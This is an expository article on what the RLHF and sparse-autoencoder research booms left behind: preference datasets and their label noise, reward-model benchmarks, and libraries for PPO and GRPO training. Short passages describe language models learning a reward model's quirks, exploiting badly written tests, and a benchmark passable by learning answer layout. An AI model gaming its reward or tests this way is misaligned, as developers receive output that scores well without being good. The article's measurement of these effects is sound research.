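# Lasting tools, datasets and trained researchers left by alignment method booms

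## The two booms and what counts as a lasting product

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Two methods have drawn a large share of its people, money and papers. The first, from 2022, was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. The second, from late 2023, was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks a model's internal numbers down into parts a person may be able to understand. Each period was a boom, a few years in which one method dominates a field's attention. Both booms have cooled, leaving behind datasets, software, trained networks and many people who learned to do research by working on these methods.

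RLHF changes how a model behaves, while an SAE lets researchers look inside a model without changing it.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Researchers first used RLHF around 2017 to train simulated robots and players of Atari games, and later to train language models to summarise text. Its boom began with two papers in the spring of 2022. In March, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that followed instructions far better than the original. In April, Anthropic published its counterpart, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). RLHF has three steps and usually starts from a model that can already hold a conversation or follow simple instructions.

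First, people compare answers to create preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer someone judged better. Developers collect comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Another reason, which Lambert gives in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs, so this method gathers comparisons quickly. Anthropic's crowdworkers instead talked with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Both methods produce noisy labels. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

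The second step turns those labels into a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r, the score. Training lowers this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Applied to the difference in scores, it gives the predicted probability that a person would prefer the chosen answer. If the two answers score the same, that probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, the loss drops to 0.13, and if it scores two points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. A score is meaningful only in comparison with another score. Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on the choices of contractors whose labels they had held out of training, and the models picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time. The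 contractors often disagreed among themselves too, so this accuracy is better than it first appears.

In the third step the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model only approximates human judgment, so enough optimization will find answers that it overrates. Bai and colleagues measured this by splitting their data in half, training one reward model on each half, and optimizing a language model against the first while scoring it with the second. The two reward models' scores roughly agreed for about 150,000 training samples. After that the first scored answers higher than the second did, a sign that the language model was learning the quirks of the first reward model. The usual remedy, which OpenAI also used, is to subtract from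 the reward a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point.

The excitement arose because OpenAI's labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later shortcut, still needs the preference pairs but skips the reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference point.

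### Sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation. Some of these numbers are the outputs of individual neurons. It is often hard to understand a model by working out what each neuron responds to, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 Anthropic paper by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, describes a single neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

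The usual explanation for such mixed neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If a model gives each concept its own direction, the concepts interfere with each other slightly, which does little harm as long as only a few are present at once. On this view, the activation contains the concepts, but their directions don't line up with the neurons, so researchers have to find them.

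An SAE is an attempt to find them. It takes in an activation x and works in two stages. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant to each result and sets every negative result to zero. What comes out is a long list of numbers f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, one for each latent, which is the name for an entry in the SAE's learned list of directions. Most of the numbers should be zero; this is the sparse code. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, each in the amount that the code gives, plus a constant b:

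x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to lower a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total size of the code and stands in for the number of active latents, which is awkward to minimise directly. The constant λ sets the weight of the second part relative to the first. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that a high λ gives codes with few active latents but loses information, while a low λ gives faithful reconstructions with so many active latents that they are hard to read. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest latents.

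Training an SAE requires no labels. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and the SAE they examined most closely had 4,096 latents. The loss doesn't require latents to be meaningful to humans, so researchers have to check afterwards whether they are. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), which appeared a few weeks before the Anthropic paper, automated this check. A language model read passages on which a latent was active, wrote a description of the latent, and then used the description to predict its activity on other text. The score measured how well the predictions matched the latent's actual activity. SAE latents scored higher than the alternatives on average, but the advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last. One latent was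 active only on apostrophes, and removing it made the model less likely to write the "s" after the apostrophe in words like "let's".

These two papers, from September and October 2023, mark the start of the SAE boom. Their premise is now in dispute. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and that in image models a few ordinary architecture changes make nearly all the neurons in a once-baffling layer easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in language models are sparse and predictable and can be described briefly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually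 detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These findings are a few weeks old, but if they hold up, neurons were easier to interpret than the field believed when it trained so many SAEs.

Two simpler tools come up constantly alongside SAEs, often as competing methods. One is the linear probe, a classifier that detects a single known property. A researcher collects activations from, for example, harmful and harmless prompts, labels them, and fits a weighted sum of the activation's entries that separates the two groups. Probes take little compute, but they can only detect properties that someone has already thought to label.

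Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. The direction may come from an SAE. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, a Google explainer (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), increases the activation of a latent for cats and shows the model's answers shifting accordingly. The direction may also be the difference between the model's average activations on prompts that have some quality and its average activations on prompts that lack it.

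### How the booms cooled

RLHF stopped being exciting because it worked. Lambert describes it as a mature core method, and chatbot developers now collect preferences from ordinary users during everyday use. Much research has since gone to verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as a passing test, replaces the preference. But companies that train assistants now treat learning from preferences as a normal stage of production.

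SAEs fared worse once researchers compared them with simple alternatives on practical tasks. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) trained probes on SAE latents and compared them with ordinary probes under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and wrong labels. The SAE probes had no consistent advantage. Steering has produced similar results. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) cite a benchmark on controlling the language a model answers in, where directions from plain subtraction scored 84.5 and directions built from SAE latents scored 42.3. They add that the two methods acted on different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

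Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritised SAE research in 2025, and its members explained why at the end of that year in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They still call SAEs a powerful tool for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but the technique did not seem useful enough to them to justify the resources the field was putting into it.

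How disappointing this was depended on what people had hoped for. In a discussion of DeepMind's results, Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, said that many had seen SAEs as a step towards a complete and accurate inventory of what goes on inside a model. Those people had to lower their expectations a lot. Marks had to lower them less, having thought of SAEs as a kind of fancy clustering loosely tied to the model's workings. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the researcher who blogs as agarriga thinks people have become too pessimistic, but concedes that SAEs account for only about 80% of the variation in the activations they reconstruct.

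SAEs are still in use alongside other tools. In the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists SAE features as one of several practical means of investigating the model's behaviour. Researchers are also still developing new methods. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replace the sparse code with a written description: one copy of a model puts an activation into words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from those words. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reported that Anthropic's team had shifted substantially over the past year from its main aim of decomposing models into interpretable components towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

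The two endings affect the booms' products differently. Demand for RLHF products should be steady because everyone still trains on preferences, but large companies can make their own, and old datasets have to compete with newer ones. It is less clear whether anyone outside a shrinking speciality still wants SAE products.

### What counts as lasting

A dataset, tool, trained network or trained person counts as a lasting product of a boom if people other than its makers still use it, for work they value now, when the method is no longer the centre of attention.

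A library that only its authors run fails that test, however good the code. So does a dataset that people download out of habit or cite as history but don't use in their work. The last condition matters because almost everything looks useful in the middle of a boom, when thousands of people need the same things at once. A set of trained SAEs used only by people writing more papers about SAEs is a borderline case. Those users are real and may value the work, but their use is weaker evidence of lasting worth than use by someone who wants to investigate a model and doesn't care about SAEs. A trained researcher passes if they have a job in which others rely on their work, whether or not it involves the method they learned on.

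Besides lasting products, a boom can leave a method in use and knowledge of whether and where that method works. A single paper can supply all three. Bai and colleagues trained an assistant that people preferred, which is the method in use. They also found that this training barely reduced large models' performance on other tasks but hurt small models, which is knowledge. The only candidate for a lasting product is their set of helpfulness comparisons, which they put online for anyone to download. They hoped such releases would become standard practice.

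Separating products from methods and findings prevents some easy mistakes. The commercial success of chatbots is strong evidence that RLHF is useful as a method, but very little evidence that any particular dataset from 2022 is still useful. Likewise, the finding that a probe that needs little compute often matches an SAE is useful, perhaps more so than many of the SAEs, but it is not a product and would still stand if every trained SAE were lost.

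The line between a finding and a tool is hardest to draw in software. Bricken and colleagues found that many latents permanently stop activating during training, and that resetting them gave better results. Anyone who installs a library that includes this procedure uses the finding along with the code, often without knowing that it was a finding.

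## Open preference datasets

Anyone who downloads a preference dataset can train a reward model or run DPO without hiring labellers. Researchers released the best-known datasets between 2020 and 2025, and papers from the second half of 2026 still use several of them for training, including an Anthropic dataset that is older than ChatGPT.

### The main releases

In 2020 OpenAI released the comparisons it had used to train a model that summarised Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the researchers supervised their paid labellers closely, giving them detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

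Anthropic's HH-RLHF, short for "helpful and harmless", followed in 2022 and had a broader purpose, training a general assistant. Bai and colleagues let their crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful, and checked the workers' writing rather than their labels. They hoped variety would make up for the lighter checking. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. For the harmlessness part, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful of its two replies, so the conversations became more harmful as they went on. Bai and colleagues came to think this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have workers pick the better reply. The dataset's MIT licence allows commercial use.

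Both of those datasets came from companies, whereas OpenAssistant was a volunteer project meant to reduce a few laboratories' control over this kind of data. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, recruited more than 13,500 people, who wrote the questions and nearly all the answers, in 35 languages, and then ranked competing answers. Points and leaderboards encouraged people to keep contributing, and a "Trollboard" showed moderators whose contributions drew the most complaints. A small number of enthusiasts still wrote a large share of the text. The dataset's Apache 2.0 licence is as permissive as Anthropic's.

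Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used a model instead of human labellers to build *UltraFeedback*. They collected four answers to each prompt from a pool of 17 language models, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They wanted to show that feedback from a model could give open-source developers the scale and variety they couldn't afford to buy from people.

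PKU-SafeRLHF is a Peking University dataset for safety research. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) asked separately which answer in each pair was more helpful and which was more harmful. They also collected a single overall preference to compare the two approaches. A model built on Llama 3 beat its starting version on harmlessness in 92.5% of comparisons after training on the separate labels, and in 86.8% after training on the single label. Helpfulness also improved.

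NVIDIA kept using paid human annotators for its HelpSteer series, which began in 2023. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons for not relying on GPT-4. GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers, it picked the better answer only 86% of the time on a standard test, and OpenAI's terms of use can restrict what companies do with data labelled by GPT-4. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA's vendors used over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Those who judged science answers needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. Three to five people judged each pair independently. NVIDIA kept the three judgments that agreed best and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. The published agreement score is very high (0.89, where 1 is perfect), partly because of this filtering. The licence, CC-BY-4.0, permits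 commercial use with attribution.

| Dataset | Released | Size | Source of answers | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | 2020 | 64,832 comparisons | OpenAI models and Reddit users | Paid labellers |
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | About 162,000 comparisons | Anthropic models | Crowdworkers |
| OpenAssistant | 2023 | 161,443 messages, giving about 18,000 pairs | Mostly volunteers | Volunteers |
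| UltraFeedback | 2023 | 63,967 prompts, giving about 340,000 pairs | 17 models | GPT-4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2024 | 166,800 comparisons | Small Llama-based models | People and AI jointly |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | 9,125 pairs | Language models | Paid annotators |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 40,476 pairs | 17 models | Paid annotators, many of them specialists |

### Cleaned versions, mixtures and tests

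Few people now use UltraFeedback as Cui and colleagues published it. DPO needs pairs, not scores, so others "binarized" the data by pairing a high-scoring answer, marked as chosen, with a lower-scoring one, marked as rejected. Early versions relied on an overall score that GPT-4 had given each answer alongside a written critique. When staff at Argilla, a maker of data-labelling software, sorted the examples by that score and read them, they found that some answers with the top score of 10 had scathing critiques. Argilla's dataset card on Hugging Face describes how the team narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

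Argilla rebuilt the pairs from the average of the four scores. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that the corrected ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. That is far more than 2,000, probably because it includes every disagreement between the two scoring methods, not just the obvious mistakes. Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo* lists the cleaned versions. A later revision removed prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Cui and colleagues had included the whole test, so any model trained on the original data had already seen the questions.

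Other people changed the answers instead of the labels. The HH-Golden dataset, which *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses, keeps the prompts from HH-RLHF but replaces the preferred answers with better ones.

Developers also mix datasets. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on UltraFeedback plus three older sets, including OpenAI's summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness data. Adding the older data raised average accuracy at predicting human choices from 66.8% to 71.0%, but almost all of the gain came on tests drawn from those same older sets. On a fourth test, which neither model had trained on, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%.

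Later mixtures look more useful. Skywork, a Chinese AI developer, combined selected examples from HelpSteer2 and several other sets. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, assembled its own mixtures for Tulu, its family of open models. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on the Skywork mixture, the Tulu 3 mixture, and the two combined. Skywork's data helped more with safety and staying on topic, while Ai2's helped more with factual accuracy. The combination beat either mixture alone for every starting model they tried. The Tulu mixture can also train an assistant directly, and with DPO it raised an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model's average score on nine tests from 54.1 to 60.3.

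Many developers download a reward model that someone else has trained instead of training their own on preference data. Malik and colleagues evaluated over 100 such models, including some of their own. To choose a model, developers need tests, which are themselves preference datasets. The first, *RewardBench* (2024), pairs a better answer with a worse one and counts how often a reward model scores the better answer higher. Its 2,985 prompts cover chat, safety and reasoning.

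RewardBench soon became too easy for the best models, which scored above 95% by 2025. Wang and colleagues also point out that in the maths questions, the correct answers put the result in a box and the wrong ones put it after a heading, so a model could pass by learning the layout. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, a higher score on RewardBench went with poorer results when developers used the model for RLHF.

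Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to replace RewardBench. On most questions, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on the original. About 70% of the prompts came from real users and had not been published before. Leading models scored roughly 20 points lower than on the original. Researchers still use the original, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests new ways of guiding AI judges, reports results on both.

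### What a wrong label does

Argilla's discovery raises the question of how much wrong labels matter. Suppose a reward model scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.2. The sigmoid function turns the difference of 1 into a predicted preference of 73% for the chosen answer, so the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31.

If the labeller clicked the wrong button, the scores are the same but their roles are reversed, so the difference is −1, the predicted preference is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training widens or narrows the gap between the scores with a force equal to one minus the predicted preference. For this pair, a wrong label narrows the gap with a force of 0.73, about 2.7 times the 0.27 with which a correct label widens it.

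Reward models tolerate this noise because correct labels usually outnumber wrong ones. Suppose that 73% of people prefer the first answer and that 30% of labels flip at random. The first answer is then preferred in 59% of the labels (0.73 × 0.7 + 0.27 × 0.3). The loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly that percentage, which takes a gap of 0.37 between the scores instead of 1, so the first answer still ranks higher. The order disappears only when half the labels flip, and it reverses beyond that. Bai and colleagues mention an extreme case, in which researchers training GPT-2 on human preferences got a sign wrong in their code, and the resulting model wrote fluent text with the most negative sentiment possible.

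In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, an early comparison of open preference datasets, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and a set of votes from a public chatbot-comparison site. They proposed measuring how much accuracy improves as the dataset grows, how well that accuracy holds up when labels are flipped, and how different the two answers in each pair are.

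With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but their predictions clustered around 50%. This happened fastest in models trained on HH-RLHF and the chatbot votes, which suggested to Shen and colleagues that HH-RLHF was noisier to begin with. A dataset's content mattered more than its size. Training on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, the strongest set for safety, gave better results on RewardBench than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. The answers within each HH-RLHF pair were also much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, though training on more contrasting pairs clearly helped only the smallest reward model. All the models in this study were small and are now old, so its measures have held up better than its rankings of the datasets.

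More recent work confirms that accuracy is robust to label noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), corrupting 25% of labels at random lowered the average RewardBench score only from 84.3% to 80.4%. Wu's paper makes this less reassuring, because it shows that noise also shrinks the gap between a reward model's scores. Wu trained reward models of two sizes on HH-RLHF with some of the labels flipped. Flipping 10% lowered accuracy by less than one point, but flipping about 16% halved the average gap between scores in the smaller model, and flipping about 33% halved it in the larger one.

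Wu then tested whether the smaller gaps mattered in practice. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each corrupted reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and a reward model trained on the original labels graded the selections. Selection helped less as Wu flipped more labels. With 50% flipped, it was no better than choosing at random. The corrupted model's own scores still kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen no sign of a problem. The grading model was itself trained on HH-RLHF's imperfect labels, so this test can't show how much damage the dataset's existing errors do.

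Nobody knows how many of the published labels are wrong. Wu asked 50 people to label pairs from HH-RLHF, and their choices matched the published labels 56.1% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. The sample is small, and two people can disagree about an answer without either being wrong. But when Wu secretly swapped the participants' chosen answer for the other one and asked them to justify the choice, they failed to notice 91% of the time, which gives little reason to trust a single judgment.

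*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) found inconsistencies in datasets labelled by models as well as those labelled by people, and argues that errors cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts. Such errors do more harm than errors on clear-cut pairs. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, the signal nearly vanished, but flipping the 30% with the widest gaps left it mostly intact.

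### How the data ages

Even a perfectly labelled dataset loses value as models improve, because its answers come from older ones. Wang and colleagues rate HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant as poor by 2025 standards, partly because their prompts are simple and, in the case of HH-RLHF, because weak models wrote the answers. These datasets give a reward model many examples of bad answers compared with mediocre ones, but training a modern assistant requires a reward model that can distinguish good answers from slightly better ones.

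RLHF works best with on-policy data, meaning pairs whose answers come from the model in training or a closely related model. A reward model is less reliable on answers unlike those it trained on. Bai and colleagues therefore retrained their assistant roughly weekly for about five weeks, gave each new version to crowdworkers, and added the new comparisons to the data. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistants. An outsider who downloads HH-RLHF gets the comparisons from that process but can't repeat it with the same models.

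The best recent evidence comes from Malik and colleagues, who used 17 reward models in turn to train the same Tulu model with reinforcement learning. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced almost equally good assistants. The results were much worse when the reward model had been built on a different starting model from the assistant, or had trained only on Skywork's prompts while the assistant trained on Tulu's. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model rather than simply download the model.

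Lambert cites this work in support of on-policy data, but also says that the need for such data is not well documented. The experiment varied the reward model's starting point and its prompts, rather than holding them fixed and comparing fresh answers with old ones, so it provides limited evidence about the effect of a dataset's age.

Prompts stay useful longer than answers because anyone can have newer models answer the same prompts. NVIDIA did this for HelpSteer3-Preference, whose coding and multilingual prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared before April 2023. Labels can also be replaced. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) takes 155,577 human votes from a chatbot-comparison site and makes a second version in which Google's Gemini chooses between the answers instead.

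The labellers' habits are harder to remove. People often prefer the longer of two answers, so the reward model learns to reward length for its own sake, and the assistant learns to write at length. Stiennon and colleagues had already found in 2020 that longer summaries explained about a third of the advantage their larger model gained from human feedback.

Careful labelling hasn't eliminated reward models' bias towards longer answers. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the English part of HelpSteer3-Preference and tested it on pairs of short answers. It picked the correct answer 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% when they made the wrong answer longer. For a reward model trained on the multilingual part, which a different vendor's annotators had labelled, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. So the bias depends a good deal on the particular data, and buyers of that data can reduce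 it.

Models pick up other habits from preference data as well. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that models standing in for human judges favoured answers with lists and headings 89.5% of the time, and often disagreed with people about vague or jargon-filled answers. Its remedy is to add pairs in which the padded or vague version is rejected, which can correct a bias once somebody has noticed it.

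### Why so little human data is open

New human labels are rarely released to replace older data, and the first reason is money. Lambert puts a small contract for human preference data at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Buyers often throw out much of the early batches while they and the vendor work out what good labels look like. Teams without a working training pipeline may not be able to use the later batches either, and Lambert thinks that millions of dollars' worth of this data never reaches a finished model. Labelling the 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference took over 120,000 judgments, at least three per pair, and each judgment came with a written justification.

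Vendor contracts can also prevent release. According to Lambert, the default terms often forbid the buyer to release the data, sometimes in the fine print. A company that wants to publish has to negotiate for that right before the work starts. Model-written answers can carry restrictions too. NVIDIA avoided any text written by ChatGPT, even in the earlier turns of a conversation, and made an agreement with the French developer Mistral so that it could release answers from two of Mistral's models.

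Commercial advantage also matters, though companies seldom give it as the reason. Bai and colleagues noted in 2022 that organisations could cite user privacy to justify not sharing alignment data. They wanted companies to store this data separately from commercial data and share it openly. They also suggested that an independent organisation with legal, ethical and cultural expertise could build a high-quality public dataset.

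Little of this has come about. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The HelpSteer series comes closest, and Wang and colleagues publish their annotator guidelines. But the series depends on one company, which sells chips for training models and so has its own reasons to share the data. Most newcomers instead use model-generated labels or a ready-made reward model.

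### What old datasets are still good for

Students can learn the whole method on these datasets. Hugging Face's *Preference datasets* offers several of the old sets in a single format for TRL, a popular training library, including 46,200 pairs from HH-RLHF and 63,100 from UltraFeedback. These sets are small enough for modest hardware. Wu's smaller reward model had only 86 million parameters, and Ji and colleagues deliberately built PKU-SafeRLHF around models that a university group could train on one machine with eight GPUs. The datasets' flaws are also useful for teaching, because a student who trains on UltraFeedback can look up its known errors and check whether the model has learned them.

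Researchers who invent new training methods use the old datasets to compare them with other methods. The age of the answers matters little for this purpose, as long as everyone uses the same ones. *PLC-DPO*, from August 2026, runs its main experiments on a binarized version of UltraFeedback, flipping up to 30% of the labels and giving every method the same corrupted pairs. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) does something similar with HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Reddit summaries.

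People who didn't make these datasets are using them, and companies still train on preferences, so they would have a use for a better method. But the tests are poorly designed because they flip labels at random, which is convenient, while real errors seem to cluster on the hard pairs, where they do the most damage. A method that handles random flips well on a 2023 dataset may not help a company with new data and confused annotators.

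Old data is also good for studying bias, and its age is almost an advantage because models trained on it have already been released. *Helpful or Safe?* re-scores 500 examples from UltraFeedback to see whether helpfulness or safety is favored when the two conflict. GPT-4 scored several qualities of each response separately, but the binarized version marks a single response as the winner, and everyone who trains on it inherits that choice. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) removes from HH-RLHF every conversation whose prompt mentions one of 50 identity terms, to see how the dataset's uneven coverage of social groups affects the safety of models trained on it. Outsiders can run such checks only on data they can download, which rules out most of the human preference data used to train today's leading assistants.

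## Software for training models on feedback

Training on a preference dataset requires software. Training a reward model or running DPO is fairly simple, because the program only has to read pairs from a file and lower a loss. Reinforcement learning is much harder, because the model has to keep writing new answers while it learns and several large networks have to run together. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) wrote in *trlX* that the usual algorithm quickly becomes a challenge to implement and scale up. Open-source libraries took over this work, and the best of them have stayed useful longer than the datasets because little of their code depends on where the reward comes from.

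### What happens in one training step

InstructGPT was trained with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that runs PPO with four networks: the language model in training, a frozen copy of its starting version (the reference model), the reward model, and a critic, which predicts how well an unfinished answer will score.

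While the language model generates answers, the library records the probability the model assigned to each token in them. The reward model then scores the finished answers.

Next, the library subtracts the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. For each token, a common estimate of this penalty is

penalty = β log( p / p_ref )

where p is the token's probability under the model in training, p_ref is its probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If p is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.3, the logarithm is 0.69, so with β at 0.1 the reward falls by 0.07.

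The library then calculates each token's advantage A, which measures how much better the answer turned out than the critic predicted at that point. In the simplest version, A is the reward still to come minus the critic's prediction. If the critic predicted 1.0 and the remaining reward is 1.5, the advantage is 0.5, and training makes the token more likely. With a remaining reward of 0.2, the advantage would be −0.8, and training would make the token less likely.

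Finally, the library updates the language model to raise this quantity, averaged over all the tokens:

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and "clip" holds ρ within the stated range. With ε at 0.2, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. Clipping therefore limits how far one batch of answers can move the model, and the penalty limits its drift over the whole run. The library also trains the critic on the actual scores, then starts again with new prompts.

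Generating the answers often takes over 90% of a training run's time, according to Hu and colleagues. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) gives an example with 64 prompts and eight answers to each. On a single H100 GPU, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about three minutes to generate all 512 answers if each is 2,000 tokens long. A 32-billion-parameter model generating 32,000 tokens per answer needs about 3.7 hours. If generation and training take turns, the GPUs reserved for training are idle during generation, and one very long answer can delay the whole batch.

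Libraries use a specialised program, such as vLLM, to generate answers, and split large models across many GPUs. Many also run generation and training on separate GPUs, with a queue of finished answers between them, so that neither has to wait for the other. Some answers then come from a slightly out-of-date version of the model, and the library has to discard them or adjust for their age. Hugging Face staff surveyed 16 libraries with this design, and eight used Ray, a general tool for coordinating work across machines.

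### From human preferences to automatic checks

This software works the same way whatever the score means. CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, the project page for trlX, one of the early large-scale libraries, includes an example in which the reward is the number of times an answer contains the word "cats". Griggs and Moritz (2025) write in *Open Source RL Libraries for LLMs* that early libraries often scored each output with either a reward model or a custom function like this one. If the function runs tests on a piece of code instead, the same software trains a model on verifiable rewards.

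The field took a detour before it made much use of this. In 2023 DPO removed generation, the reward model and the critic all at once, and a library built around PPO suddenly had a lot of unnecessary parts. Then reasoning models brought generation back. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from 2024 that has no critic. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the library compares each answer with the rest of its group:

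A = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and two are correct. Correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives 1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

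| Part of the step | RLHF with PPO | Verifiable rewards with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Generating answers | Yes | Yes, several per prompt and often much longer |
| Scoring | Reward model | Automatic check |
| Expected score | Critic | Average of the group |
| Limit on each update | Clipping | Clipping |
| Penalty for drifting from the start | Yes, using the reference model | Optional |
| Spreading work over many GPUs | Yes | Yes |

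The penalty has become optional partly because an automatic check is usually harder to exploit than a reward model, though models can still exploit a badly written test. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a collection of settings for reproducing published methods, sets the penalty to zero for one popular variant of GRPO. Removing the penalty also avoids keeping a reference model in memory.

Libraries needed more new code to train agents. An agent takes many actions, such as searching the web or running a program, before it gets a reward, so the library has to manage an environment as well as a model. Griggs and Moritz found in July 2025 that TRL, the library made by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, had no built-in support for such tasks in arbitrary environments. Other developers had already built a library called Verifiers on top of TRL to provide that support. Hugging Face later added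 tool use to TRL's GRPO trainer.

The same loop also suits distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a stronger teacher model, rather than a reward function, evaluates them. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes how several developers now train specialist models separately, then merge them into one by distillation. Software written to make models follow human preferences has thus also made them better at maths, coding and using computers.

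### Why TRL lasted and trlX did not

TRL was the first of these tools, with a repository dating from March 2020, two years before InstructGPT. An early documentation page, Hugging Face's *Trainer*, lists PPO as the supported method, in an implementation that closely follows a 2019 paper on fine-tuning from human preferences.

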